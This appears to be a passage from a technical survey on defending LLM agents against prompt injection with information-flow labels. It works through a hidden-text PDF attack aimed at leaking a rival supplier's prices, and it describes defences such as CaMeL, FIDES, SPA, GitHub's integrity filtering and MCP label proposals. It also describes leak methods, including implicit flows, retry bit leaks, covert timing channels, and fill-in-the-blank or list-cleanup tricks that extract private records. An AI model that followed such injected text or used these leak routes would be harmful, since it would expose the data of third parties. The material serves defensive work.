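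The guarantee depends on correct labels. Separate code for each data source assigns the tags, and GitHub's checker only compares sets of them, so it cannot detect a wrong tag. GitHub acknowledges that if someone takes over a maintainer's account and posts malicious comments, the system will still mark them as approved. For the manufacturer, a clerk who files Birch's contract under Alder's name would put Alder on the contract's reader list. An attacker who controlled Alder's mailbox would receive everything that Alder may read.

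It also depends on complete mediation, which means every flow must pass through the check. A company could overlook a flow like the image address that carried data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot in EchoLeak. Microsoft suggests treating any displayed link to a site outside an approved list as a public channel, so that only public data may go into it.

Some flows, which Denning calls implicit flows, are harder to find because no data appears to move. Suppose a program starts with the answer "yes", labelled as public. If Birch's price is not below Alder's, the program changes the answer to "no" and labels it as secret. If Birch's price is below Alder's, the answer stays "yes" and keeps its public label. Anyone who receives the "yes" learns that Birch is cheaper, although the label doesn't show that the answer depends on Birch's contract.

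Garby and colleagues found a leak of this type in CaMeL, a defence that runs model-written code under label checks. They found another in ordinary code outside the part of the system that CaMeL tracks. That code tried again whenever a check blocked an attempt. Whether an attempt was blocked could reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who could keep triggering new attempts could eventually recover all of it. Both leaks were in a system designed to control information flow, so a company that adds labels to existing agents will probably miss some paths too.

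Denning deliberately left covert channels, in which a program signals through a side effect, out of the model. In Sandhu's example, one program uses up a computer's memory to signal another program that can see how much is free. An agent could in principle signal in a similar way by varying how long it takes to reply.

Finally, even correct labels can't stop a harmful flow that the policy permits. Suppose the white text doesn't request Birch's prices but tells the assistant to confirm that the manufacturer accepts the quotation. Alder is allowed to read every fact in the resulting email. The email depends on untrusted text, but so does every reply to a supplier, and the manufacturer's policy permits those replies. The harness can therefore check every label and still let through an email that may commit the company to next year's prices without anyone having decided to accept them. Requiring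 trusted data for every order would stop an agent from placing one in the ordering system based on the PDF, but not from accepting the quotation by email. To prevent that, the company has to limit how much of the reply the PDF can influence.

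## Can an agent use untrusted content without letting it choose the actions?

A model has to read Alder's PDF to answer Alder, but it does not also have to decide which records to look up or who receives an email. Several designs separate these jobs. Their developers assume that hidden text will sometimes deceive the model that reads it, so they limit what that model can do.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the common principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with current language models, so they recommend agents with narrower jobs.

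Each design needs a trusted request to start from, and Alder's email can't be that request. Suppose instead that the purchasing department has written a standing instruction to record any quotation a supplier sends and answer the supplier's questions about its own contract and invoices.

### One model plans and another reads

In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern. A planning model can request tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. The harness carries values between them. For Alder's PDF, the steps could be:

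1. The harness gives the planning model the standing instruction and tells it that Alder has sent an email with an attachment. It leaves out the text of both.
2. The planning model asks for a summary of the quotation.
3. The harness sends the PDF to the quarantined model and stores the answer under a name, such as SUMMARY.
4. The planning model, which sees only the name, asks the harness to email SUMMARY to the buyers.
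5. The harness replaces the name with the stored text and sends the email.

The white text reaches the quarantined model, which cannot query the contracts database. The planning model can query the database but never receives the white text, so the PDF cannot trigger a search for Birch's prices.

This protects the choice of tools but not the contents of the summary. The white text could still change the summary's price or add a false warning about Birch. The quarantined model can also disclose anything the harness gives it. If it received Birch's contract to compare with the PDF, it could put Birch's price into a reply to Alder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the quarantined model's output may also contain a new injection aimed at another model. The manufacturer would therefore have to keep the summary away from every model that can request tools, including the orchestrator's.

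### Fixing the plan before opening the PDF

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of actions before the harness opens anything untrusted. The manufacturer's plan might be:

1. Read Alder's email and PDF.
2. Look up the end date of Alder's contract.
3. Look up the payment dates of Alder's recent invoices.
4. Write a reply and send it to Alder.

The model that writes the reply may read the PDF, but its output cannot add a fifth action to the plan. It can still change the details of the four planned actions. If the second step were written as "look up the contract that the email asks about", the white text could name Birch's contract, and the agent would send it to Alder. The plan therefore has to specify the supplier's name as well as the action.

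Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe other patterns that restrict the agent further. With an action selector, the model only chooses from a list of prepared actions and never receives their results. The manufacturer could let it send the contract's end date, send the payment dates, or refer the email to a buyer. White text could make the model choose the wrong action, but none of these actions would disclose another supplier's data. The harness could then remove Alder's email from the input before a model writes the reply, a step called context minimization.

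The map-reduce pattern suits a comparison of several quotations. A separate model reads each supplier's file and returns only a price, and ordinary code finds the lowest. The white text in Alder's file can change the price returned for Alder but not the one for Birch.

### CaMeL: turning the request into a program

A fixed plan can still pass the wrong data to the right tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with this. A planning model turns the trusted request into a program in a restricted form of the Python language. An interpreter, which is part of the harness, runs the program and calls the tools. It attaches tags to every value to record where the value came from and who may read it. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text. For Alder's email, a simplified program might be:

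```
quote = extract(pdf, price=number, delivery=date)
save_quotation("Alder", quote)
contract = get_contract("Alder")
send_email("Alder", contract.end_date)
```

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy engine, which is code outside the model. The policy engine applies fixed rules to the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows the call, blocks it or refers it for review.

Suppose the planning model had written a careless program that took the supplier's name from the PDF, and the white text gave the name as Birch. The interpreter would fetch Birch's contract. But Alder isn't permitted to read that contract, so the policy engine would block the email. Another policy could block any payment to an account number that came from a PDF.

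CaMeL therefore guarantees two things: text that deceives the quarantined model cannot send instructions back to the planning model, and no tool runs with values that the policies forbid. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that the second guarantee depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's use of Python is also a weakness, because features such as errors that redirect a running program make a program difficult to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. Garby and colleagues found leaks in and around CaMeL, which supports that concern.

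The planning model writes the whole program before any tool runs, so it needs a description of what each tool will return. An ordinary agent can adjust when a ledger query returns a record rather than a date. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed full descriptions of the tools' return formats to complete a reasonable share of tasks. Developers can write these with modest effort, once for each set of tools.

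Tests by other groups suggest that CaMeL stops most attacks but also prevents agents from completing many legitimate tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, on three of AgentDojo's four settings with five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Attacks on agents with these defences mostly succeeded less than 3% of the time. Against an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, one kind of attack succeeded 50% of the time and another 35%. When there was no attack, the defended agents completed from less than 30% to 67% of tasks, depending on the model and defence.

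*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared defences on newly generated cases. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL. With PromptArmor, a filter, attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. These figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests there were 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. However, Nasr and colleagues showed that filters can do much worse when attackers adapt to them. Rewording an attack does not change the tags that CaMeL attaches to a value.

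CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. For the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted results and checking labels

FIDES, a research design from Microsoft, lets the planning model decide one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how the harness handles a tool's result:

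1. It compares the label on each field of the result with the label on the conversation so far.
2. If adding the field would not make the conversation's label more restrictive, it shows the field to the planning model.
3. Otherwise, it stores the field in a variable and shows only the variable's name.
4. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or inspect it. Inspection reveals the contents and gives the conversation the more restrictive label from then on.
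5. Before every tool call, the policy engine checks the labels on the call and its arguments.

In the team's tests, the harness hid only untrusted data. The planning model could therefore see the end date in Alder's contract, which is trusted, but would see only a name in place of the PDF's text. If it inspected the PDF and the white text led it to try to email Birch's price to Alder, the label check would still block the email.

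For most messages, the policy resembled Microsoft's rule for Teams channel posts, which allows a post if the conversation is fully trusted or if every recipient is permitted to read the contents. Payments and other consequential actions always required a trusted conversation.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. Without label checks, an ordinary agent running GPT-4o allowed 152 successful attacks, excluding cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, and FIDES allowed 21. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent, but hiding data in variables let FIDES complete more tasks.

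The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed without an attack, as an average of the four settings.

| Agent | Label checks | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary | On | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES | Off | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES | On | 50% | 61% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that, with checks on for both agents, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. But a company that now runs an agent with no checks would see task completion fall from 84% to 50% or 61%. The results with o1 suggest that better models reduce this loss, because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. Each question to the quarantined model also takes extra time and tokens, which the team acknowledges but did not measure.

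Two choices in the tests limit how far the zero result generalizes. The team marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack used, but a company has to guess which fields an attacker will use. And for actions such as payments, the policy checked whether trusted data had led to the call but didn't check the labels on the arguments. A payment to Alder that was part of a trusted plan could still have used a fraudster's account number from a variable. A stricter policy could require trusted arguments too, but it would block more tasks.

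FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It stops an agent from copying protected data to a place where an unauthorised person can read it, but it does not stop implicit flows, such as information an observer can infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive for practical use. FIDES also allows hidden white text to distort a summary for a buyer, as long as the text triggers no forbidden call.

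### When the next step depends on the document

An agent asked to summarize Alder's email and send the summary to a buyer can use the same fixed sequence of tool calls whatever the email says. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent. The task "Do what the email asks, if it is reasonable" is data-dependent, because the planning model must learn something about the email before it can choose the next tool.

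By the team's own classification, data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. FIDES blocks most of these, as intended, because its policy forbids payments that depend on an untrusted file.

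The manufacturer's standing instruction lies between these extremes. The company can't predict whether a supplier will ask about a contract, an invoice or both, but it can list the questions it is willing to answer. The quarantined model can choose from that list, and the planning model can inspect the choice without reading the email. In Costa and colleagues' example, the planning model receives only a yes-or-no answer on whether an email contains a meeting request. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details and the planning model passes them to the calendar without seeing them.

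A list of actions doesn't help when the useful next step could be almost anything. Suppose Alder sends a ten-page guide to a new ordering portal and a buyer asks an agent to follow it. The agent can't do the job unless the guide determines its actions. A person can review the guide or approve the actions, or the company can decide not to automate the task.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate the drawbacks of these designs. Benchmarks let an ordinary agent act freely, but many real agents ask a person before taking consequential actions. An agent with label checks has to ask only when an action violates the policy. The paper therefore counts human approvals as well as completed tasks. On AgentDojo, basic label checks reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion.

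The team's own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so it can avoid actions that would need approval. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES with no human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask a person to endorse untrusted data before the agent reads it. For example, if a harmless email lists ten tasks, the person can endorse the email once instead of giving ten separate approvals.

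The figures do not reflect the risk of asking for fewer approvals, because the team measured approvals without any attacks and assumed that a person would agree each time. Endorsing the whole of Alder's PDF would endorse the white text too. Ten separate approvals would be more tedious, but one of them might show the buyer an unexpected query about Birch.

### What an attacker can still put in a price or a date

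The quarantined model is safer when the harness limits the form of its answer. With constrained decoding, the harness lets the model generate only text that fits a given format, such as a date or an item from a fixed list. FIDES can include this format in the label, so a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted PDF but reject a paragraph. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results do not show how well it works.

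The number of possible answers limits the PDF's influence. An answer chosen from *n* possibilities can carry at most log₂ *n* bits of information.

| Answer | Possible values | Most it can carry | What the white text could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a quotation | 2 | 1 bit | Make the agent record a quotation that doesn't exist, or ignore a real one |
| One of five kinds of request | 5 | 2.3 bits | Make the agent answer the wrong question |
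| A delivery date in the next 365 days | 365 | 8.5 bits | Give a date that Alder cannot meet |
| Free text | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Add false claims or new instructions |

A date or a price cannot contain the sentence "send me Birch's prices", but it can be false. Alder's visible quotation might be 42 cents a box while the white text makes the model extract 24, which is also a valid price. A program that ranks suppliers by price would then put Alder first.

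Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept a similar risk in an agent that searches files for invoices. An attacker can write a file that the agent wrongly marks as an invoice, but could achieve the same by sending a real invoice. Alder could likewise state a false price openly. A hidden false price is harder to catch, though, because a buyer who opens the PDF to check sees 42 cents. The harness could reject prices far from last year's, or have the buyer confirm the extracted price before placing an order.

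Several small answers can also reveal a secret together. If Birch's price is a whole number of cents from 30 to 50, there are 21 possible prices. Five well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right one, because they can distinguish 32 possibilities. A policy that lets the agent reveal one bit about Birch's contract must therefore limit how many times the agent may do so.

The harness can't make every value safe by checking its form, because a fraudster's bank account number has the same form as Alder's. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore ties each permission to a particular use. For example, the PDF may supply the price in a quotation record, but not the supplier, the account number or the field that marks an order as approved. Permission to use the price in that record does not allow the agent to use it as the amount of a payment.

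The action itself also needs permission, so text in the PDF cannot make the agent repeat an order or place it early. If the action includes something another system will execute, such as a database command, the permission must cover the exact effect of running it. A gate checks all these permissions against one fixed description of the action just before the harness carries it out.

Santos-Grueiro's agent safely completed 231 of 400 software-development tasks, and the test found no action that got past the gate without permission. The gate guarantees only that an action has the required permission, not that the work is good or the permitted values are true. It would block an order that the white text had approved, but not a false price in the quotation record.

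### Planning across several requests

AgentDojo clears the agent's memory after each task, but an attack can take effect in a later task. Girrens and Wang imagine a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that lists an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The agent's plan on Tuesday is the one the user wants, but the money goes to the attacker.

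Their design, SPA, keeps labels on stored data and follows these steps for each request:

1. The planning model writes a complete plan in a small language with only six kinds of step.
2. Before running any tool, a checker works out the label on every value. If the plan includes a condition that depends on Alder's PDF, the checker treats every action under that condition as untrusted.
3. If any tool call breaks the policy, the checker rejects the whole plan. The planning model does not get a second try.
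4. Otherwise, the harness runs the plan exactly as written and stores the results with their labels.
5. For a later request, the planning model sees a description of each stored result, such as "payment details from Alder's invoice", but not the contents. If the new plan uses the result, its old label comes back with it.

If the payment tool required trusted data, a payment on Tuesday would fail the check because the account number would still have Monday's untrusted label.

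To test this, Girrens and Wang built AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each AgentDojo task into two to five successive requests. They ran both benchmarks with GPT-5.4 nano.

| Benchmark | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

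The 0.2% includes two runs in which the checker had already rejected the plan. On both benchmarks, the label checks reduced task completion by 24 to 27 percentage points. They prevented almost no measured attacks, because writing the plan first had left few to prevent. About half of the AgentDojo runs with checks on ended in a rejected plan, typically because the plan passed an untrusted result to a tool that required trusted data. Many legitimate tasks require this, such as entering a supplier's price in an order.

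These tests provide little evidence about attacks stored in memory for later requests. When Girrens and Wang let the planning model read the stored contents directly, the attack success rate on AgentDojo-MQ rose only to 0.6%. However, they concede that the attack they used, a standard AgentDojo attack not designed to wait for a later request, hardly tests this route. The case for keeping labels on stored data still depends mostly on reasoning such as the invoice example.

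SPA did show that a planning model can use stored results without reading them. With label checks on, later plans retrieved the result they needed in 90% of cases where an earlier request had saved it. In an optional mode that also hides tool descriptions, in case their authors have put instructions in them, about three-quarters of runs failed because SPA could not match the tools the plan called for with the tools available.

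### Leaks that need no injected instruction

Even an agent that never follows an outsider's hidden instructions can disclose too much while doing an ordinary task. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose prompts told them to check a requester's identity and obtain consent before sharing private information. Known attacks, such as pretending to have consent, obtained 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items, while three new methods obtained 44% to 76%.

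An attacker can share a document with a blank section and invite the agent to fill it in. The agent treats this as collaboration rather than a request for information, so it never starts the consent check. Alder could do this by sharing a spreadsheet titled "packaging market overview" with an empty column for current prices.

In another method, the attacker mixes true and invented records and asks the agent to clean up the list. The agent reveals the true records by deleting the invented ones, without writing any information itself. If Alder listed six possible prices for Birch's boxes and the agent deleted the five wrong ones, Alder would learn the correct price. In a third method, the attacker makes the request through one channel and collects the information through another, so the agent does not connect the two.

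A fixed plan wouldn't prevent these leaks if an employee had asked the agent to complete the spreadsheet. A label on Birch's price would prevent them, provided that the harness checked every change to a shared file, including deletions, the way it would check a message to everyone who can open the file.

Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, works in this way. It assigns each record an owner based on where the record came from, and code outside the agent's model intercepts every call that writes or shares data. When necessary, a separate model call checks whether the proposed output paraphrases or hints at the protected records. That call does not include the conversation with the attacker, so the attacker has less opportunity to influence it.

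Across eight attacks, FlowSeal limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of protected items. Agents using it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. FlowSeal's comparison relies on a model's judgment, so it can miss a sufficiently indirect hint. Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection, so their results don't cover a case in which Alder combines the shared spreadsheet with white text.

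## How are labels carried and enforced in existing software?

Most of the label checks described so far ran in research systems, where one team controlled the tools, the harness and the test data. A company usually buys these parts from different vendors. If the manufacturer's contracts database attaches a reader list to Birch's price but the manufacturer's agent software discards the list, a later check cannot determine who may see the price. MCP already connects products from many vendors, so several attempts to carry labels between them build on it.

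### One tool call through a labelling gateway

Microsoft has built prototypes that put labels in `_meta`, a field that MCP provides for extra information about a tool call or its result. Software that doesn't recognise the labels ignores them, so existing products still work, though without the protection. If a tool's server doesn't supply labels, a gateway can add them. A gateway is a component that agents' traffic must pass through and that can apply rules to it.

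Suppose one agent both looks up contracts and sends email. It has read Alder's PDF, and the white text in it leads the agent's model to request Birch's contract.

1. The harness sends the request to the gateway, along with the label on the conversation so far: untrusted, and readable by Alder, purchasing and finance.
2. The gateway forwards the request to the contracts database and receives the contract.
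3. A short function written for this tool works out the label. The record names Birch as the supplier, so Birch, purchasing and finance may read it.
4. The gateway puts this label in the result's `_meta` field and returns both to the harness.
5. The harness combines the two reader lists, which leaves only purchasing and finance.
6. The model asks to email Alder. Before running the call, the harness passes it to a policy engine with the new label. Alder is not on the reader list, so the policy engine blocks the email or refers it to a person.

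A label can cover a whole tool call or a single field. For example, the harness could mark an email's text as untrusted but its recipient as trusted, because the recipient came from the company's own supplier list.

The prototypes express policies in Rego, a language for writing access rules as code. A Rego policy receives the proposed tool call as structured data and returns a decision to allow it, deny it or ask a person. The policy can also call read-only tools to look up facts. For example, before a message goes to a Teams channel, the policy fetches the current list of members, so someone who joined yesterday counts as a recipient.

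For each tool, a developer has to describe the format of the results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy. The gateway can evaluate a policy, but this protects the agent only if the harness requests the evaluation and acts on the decision.

### GitHub filters what an agent reads

GitHub's Agentic Workflows compare labels earlier, before text reaches the model. An MCP gateway intercepts the agent's requests for GitHub content and removes any item whose integrity level is too low. GitHub defines five levels:

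| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that are now part of the project's main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from the project's owners, members and collaborators; trusted bots; everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from people with no connection to the project |
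| Blocked | Content from accounts the maintainers have blocked |

A workflow's `min-integrity` setting is the lowest integrity level of the items its agent may see. When it is set to "approved", the agent receives only approved and merged items. No setting lets blocked items through.

A component called a guard assigns the levels. GitHub's guard, for instance, marks a comment from a collaborator as approved. Because the checker only compares levels, GitHub could add another data source, such as the project tracker Jira, just by writing a new guard.

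Maintainers can override the guard's level for particular people or items. The gateway applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the maintainers have blocked the author, it blocks the item.
2. If the item has a refusal tag, such as "needs-security-review", its level falls to "none".
3. If the author is on a list of trusted users, the level rises to at least "approved".
4. If the item has an approval tag, the level rises to at least "approved".
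5. Otherwise, the item keeps the guard's level.

An issue that a maintainer has tagged for security review stays hidden from an agent that requires approved content, even if a trusted contractor wrote it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions change an item's level only if maintainers turn that feature on.

By default, public repositories have a minimum of "approved" and private ones have no filter. Adding a filter to a private repository would change little, because everything in it already counts as approved. If an employee at the manufacturer pasted Alder's email into a private issue, the white text would count as approved even though nobody had decided to endorse it.

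Another gap involves scripts that run before the agent starts. GitHub checks what they fetch against the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories, but not against the lists of blocked users or refusal tags. A script could therefore save text that the agent could not have fetched itself.

Filtering works best when an agent doesn't need to read text from strangers. A workflow that sorts bug reports from the public needs a lower setting, and GitHub advises reviewing the output of a workflow set to "none" before applying it. The manufacturer has the same problem. Alder will never be a member of the company, so a strict filter would remove the emails that the agents are supposed to answer.

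### GitHub checks what an agent writes

Safe outputs, another part of Agentic Workflows, limit the damage when an agent reads hostile text. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) lets the agent read from GitHub but not write to it. If the agent tries to post a comment, a gateway adds the proposal to a file. After the agent finishes, a separate job with write permission reads the file, checks each proposal and carries out those that pass.

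The workflow's author chooses which kinds of change to allow and how many, such as at most three pull requests per run in the example from GitHub's *Under the hood*. The job also removes secrets and unwanted web addresses from the text. Unless the author allows any target, the job comments on the issue specified in the workflow's settings or by the event that started the workflow, regardless of which issue the agent chose.

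The agent runs in a sealed-off container. It can reach tools only through the gateway and the internet only through a firewall. Other components hold the passwords and access keys. Without this isolation, an agent that could run commands might find a key and write to GitHub directly. GitHub's threat model excludes side channels and covert channels, such as the timing of a reply, so the isolation doesn't address them.

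Agents can also save notes for later runs. GitHub keeps a separate branch of these notes for each integrity level, so a run that has read strangers' comments cannot add notes to the branch for more trusted runs. Adding them would break Biba's rule, because it would affect how far later runs can trust the notes. The specification calls this a Bell-LaPadula violation, but Bell-LaPadula concerns who may read the notes.

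The manufacturer could use the same design for email. The correspondence agent would save a draft, and a separate program with the mail password would send it only to the supplier whose message started the task. White text could no longer redirect the reply to a new address. But the program would still send Alder a reply containing Birch's price, because the type of message and the recipient would both be permitted. GitHub acknowledges a similar remaining risk, that an agent may write plausible but inappropriate content within its limits.

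A confidentiality check could stop that reply, but GitHub has not deployed one. In its 2026 post on integrity filtering, GitHub said that its software tracked where private data went but did not prevent leaks, and that it planned to enforce secrecy later. That appears not to have changed, since GitHub's current guide to the feature lists integrity settings but no secrecy settings. Until GitHub enforces secrecy, the main protection against a leak like GitLost is to restrict which repositories the agent can read.

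### What Microsoft has released

Agent Framework is Microsoft's kit for building agents. Its security module, named FIDES after the research design, adds label checks through one configuration object. It uses two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted, and three confidentiality levels: public, private and user identity, which covers personal details and credentials. Developers can block a tool from running once the agent has read anything untrusted, and can set the highest confidentiality level the tool accepts.

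These three levels form a single scale, so Alder's contract and Birch's would both be private. An email tool that accepted private data could send Birch's price to Alder. If the tool accepted only public data, it could not send Alder the end date of its own contract. The reader lists in Microsoft's MCP prototype avoid this problem.

If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, the module treats them as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as secure by default, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality, where "public" is the least restrictive level. If a contracts lookup were unlabelled, the module would treat every supplier's prices as public, and the confidentiality check would let an agent email them to anyone. The manufacturer should change the confidentiality default to "private".

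Once untrusted text enters the conversation, the rest of the run remains untrusted. Microsoft is considering ways to relax this rule, including letting labels weaken when the harness shortens the conversation. Weakening labels this way would need a separate safeguard, since a summary can preserve an injected instruction.

A developer can first run the module without blocking anything and check the log for legitimate actions that it would have stopped. As Microsoft and GitHub describe them, the parts that a company could try in 2026 are at different stages:

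| Part | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub integrity filtering | Available, and on by default for public repositories | Does not prevent leaks of private data |
| GitHub safe outputs | Available; the specification is a working draft | Permits harmful text in an allowed form |
| Labels in GitHub's MCP server | Optional; the user turns them on with a setting | Labels a result as a whole |
| Label checks in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent | Experimental and off by default | Cover some GitHub tools and no other MCP servers |
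| Microsoft's labelling gateway | Open-source prototype | Supports selected tools from Microsoft's workplace products |
| Agent Framework security module | Included in the main Python package but marked experimental | No .NET version yet; three confidentiality levels |

### A proposed standard for labels in MCP

Labels in `_meta` help only if the software at both ends interprets them the same way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had standard tool annotations since March 2025. Four of them are true-or-false hints about whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to call twice, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If a server gives no hints, software should assume the riskier answer to each.

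These hints describe a tool, so they stay the same whatever the tool returns. A mail search has the same annotations whether it finds a note from the finance director or Alder's PDF. SEP-1913, a Specification Enhancement Proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add annotations to the results themselves. A summary in the discussion of a related proposal, the Model Context Protocol's SEP-1862, lists five fields. `sensitiveHint` rates the data's sensitivity as low, medium or high, and `privateHint` marks private data. `openWorldHint` concerns contact with the outside world, `maliciousActivityHint` flags a suspected attack, and `attribution` records sources. A server could annotate each item separately when a search returns a mixture.

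The proposal also has rules for combining annotations during a session, which Model Context Protocol (2026) summarizes. Sensitivity can rise but never fall. A true-or-false hint stays true once any result has made it true, and the list of sources only grows. If an agent read Alder's PDF and then Birch's contract, the session's annotations might be:

| Field | Alder's PDF | Birch's contract | Session after both |
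|---|---|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | Low | High | High |
| `privateHint` | False | True | True |
| `openWorldHint` | True | False | True |
| `attribution` | Alder's PDF | Birch's contract | Both |

The host application could then refuse to run any tool that sends data outside the company. But the first three fields would be the same whether the agent had read Alder's own contract or Birch's, so a policy would have to use the list of sources to allow the legitimate reply and block the other.

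SEP-1913 is not part of the standard. Morrow published a first version in November 2025, and Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed it as a draft in 2026. The group behind the charter can make recommendations but not binding decisions, and it was still asking whether results should have annotations at all. The project's list of accepted and final proposals, with entries as recent as October 2026, does not include SEP-1913.

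### What if a server mislabels its own data?

SEP-1913 relies on each server to describe its own results. The developer of a hostile server could mark an injected instruction as harmless, just as they could describe a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem during discussion of the first tool annotations, asking how software could use a hint known to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that software should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server.

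A company could keep a registry of servers that its staff have vetted, and let its agents use and accept annotations from only those servers. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, points out that MCP gives a host no way to decide which servers it may use, for how sensitive a task, or which of their tools are acceptable. He proposes an extension to deal with this, because his company needed to connect its agent safely to Google's mail, calendar and file servers. Stacklok's *tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* also argues for a layer of software that makes annotations trustworthy. Metere's company and Stacklok both have a commercial interest in the subject.

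Vetting can establish who runs a server and what it should do, but some of the server's labels may still be wrong. For example, an honest vendor's ledger server may mark all its records as trusted even though some description fields contain text from suppliers' invoices.

The company's own gateway can also set the labels. For servers that provide none, Microsoft suggests treating results from tools that deal with the outside world as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private, as a precaution. The gateway can apply these rules without relying on the server's claims about a particular result, though someone the company trusts must still decide which tools deal with the outside world.

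A gateway could combine the server's label with the one from its own rule by taking their join, which keeps the restrictions of both. If the gateway's rule marked a result as untrusted, a server's "trusted" label would have no effect. A false label from the server could only add restrictions, so a hostile server could use one to block legitimate work but not to get an injected instruction accepted as trusted.

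Neither reply controls what a server does with the data it receives. If the records agent sends a contract to a currency converter, the converter's operator can copy the contract regardless of the labels. The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend network controls or a sealed-off environment when a company needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data.

### Checking at the gateway

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway that tracks labels and blocks calls itself, so it doesn't depend on the agent's software to enforce a decision. A developer or administrator gives each tool two labels, which can be high or low. One describes the confidentiality of the data the tool reads, and the other describes the places it writes to. The gateway keeps a level for the whole session and updates it after each call.

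Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. The agent reads a public issue, which gives the session a low level. The injected instruction then leads the agent to request a private repository, and the gateway blocks the request.

Standard confidentiality rules would allow that request. The session's label would become more restrictive, and the violation would occur only if the agent tried to publish what it had read. SAMOS blocks the request itself because, in effect, it uses "public" to mean "untrusted" as well. Using one label for both meanings makes the system simpler but stops useful work. If Alder's PDF gave a session a low level, the agent couldn't look up even Alder's own contract.

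Labelling whole tools also causes problems. GitHub's file-reading tool, for example, can open both public and private repositories, so no single label is correct. Ntousakis suggests having the tool report the confidentiality of each result, or splitting it in two. SAMOS also relies on the tools behaving correctly. Its evidence is one case study, which didn't measure blocked attacks or completed tasks.

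A gateway also has to identify which calls belong to the same session. MCP's list of final proposals includes one to make the protocol stateless and another to remove sessions. If the protocol no longer identifies a session, the gateway will need another reliable way to connect a request for Birch's contract with the PDF that prompted it.

### Checking inside the database

Even a gateway with perfect labels for each tool can miss what happens inside a query. Suppose the records agent asks for an average box price and the database returns 41 cents. The database can determine whether that figure combines ten suppliers' prices or is Birch's price alone, but the gateway can't.

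*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) proposes putting the check in the database. Each policy is a condition on the records that contributed to a row of the result. For example, the manufacturer could require any average price to use at least three suppliers' contracts. The software rewrites the agent's query so that the database counts the suppliers as it calculates the average and withholds the result if there are fewer than three. The model can't skip this check because it is part of the query the database runs.

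Defining "contributed" takes some care. Suppose a result uses one contract, *c*, matched with two invoices, *i*₁ and *i*₂. Database researchers write its origin as:

*c* × *i*₁ + *c* × *i*₂

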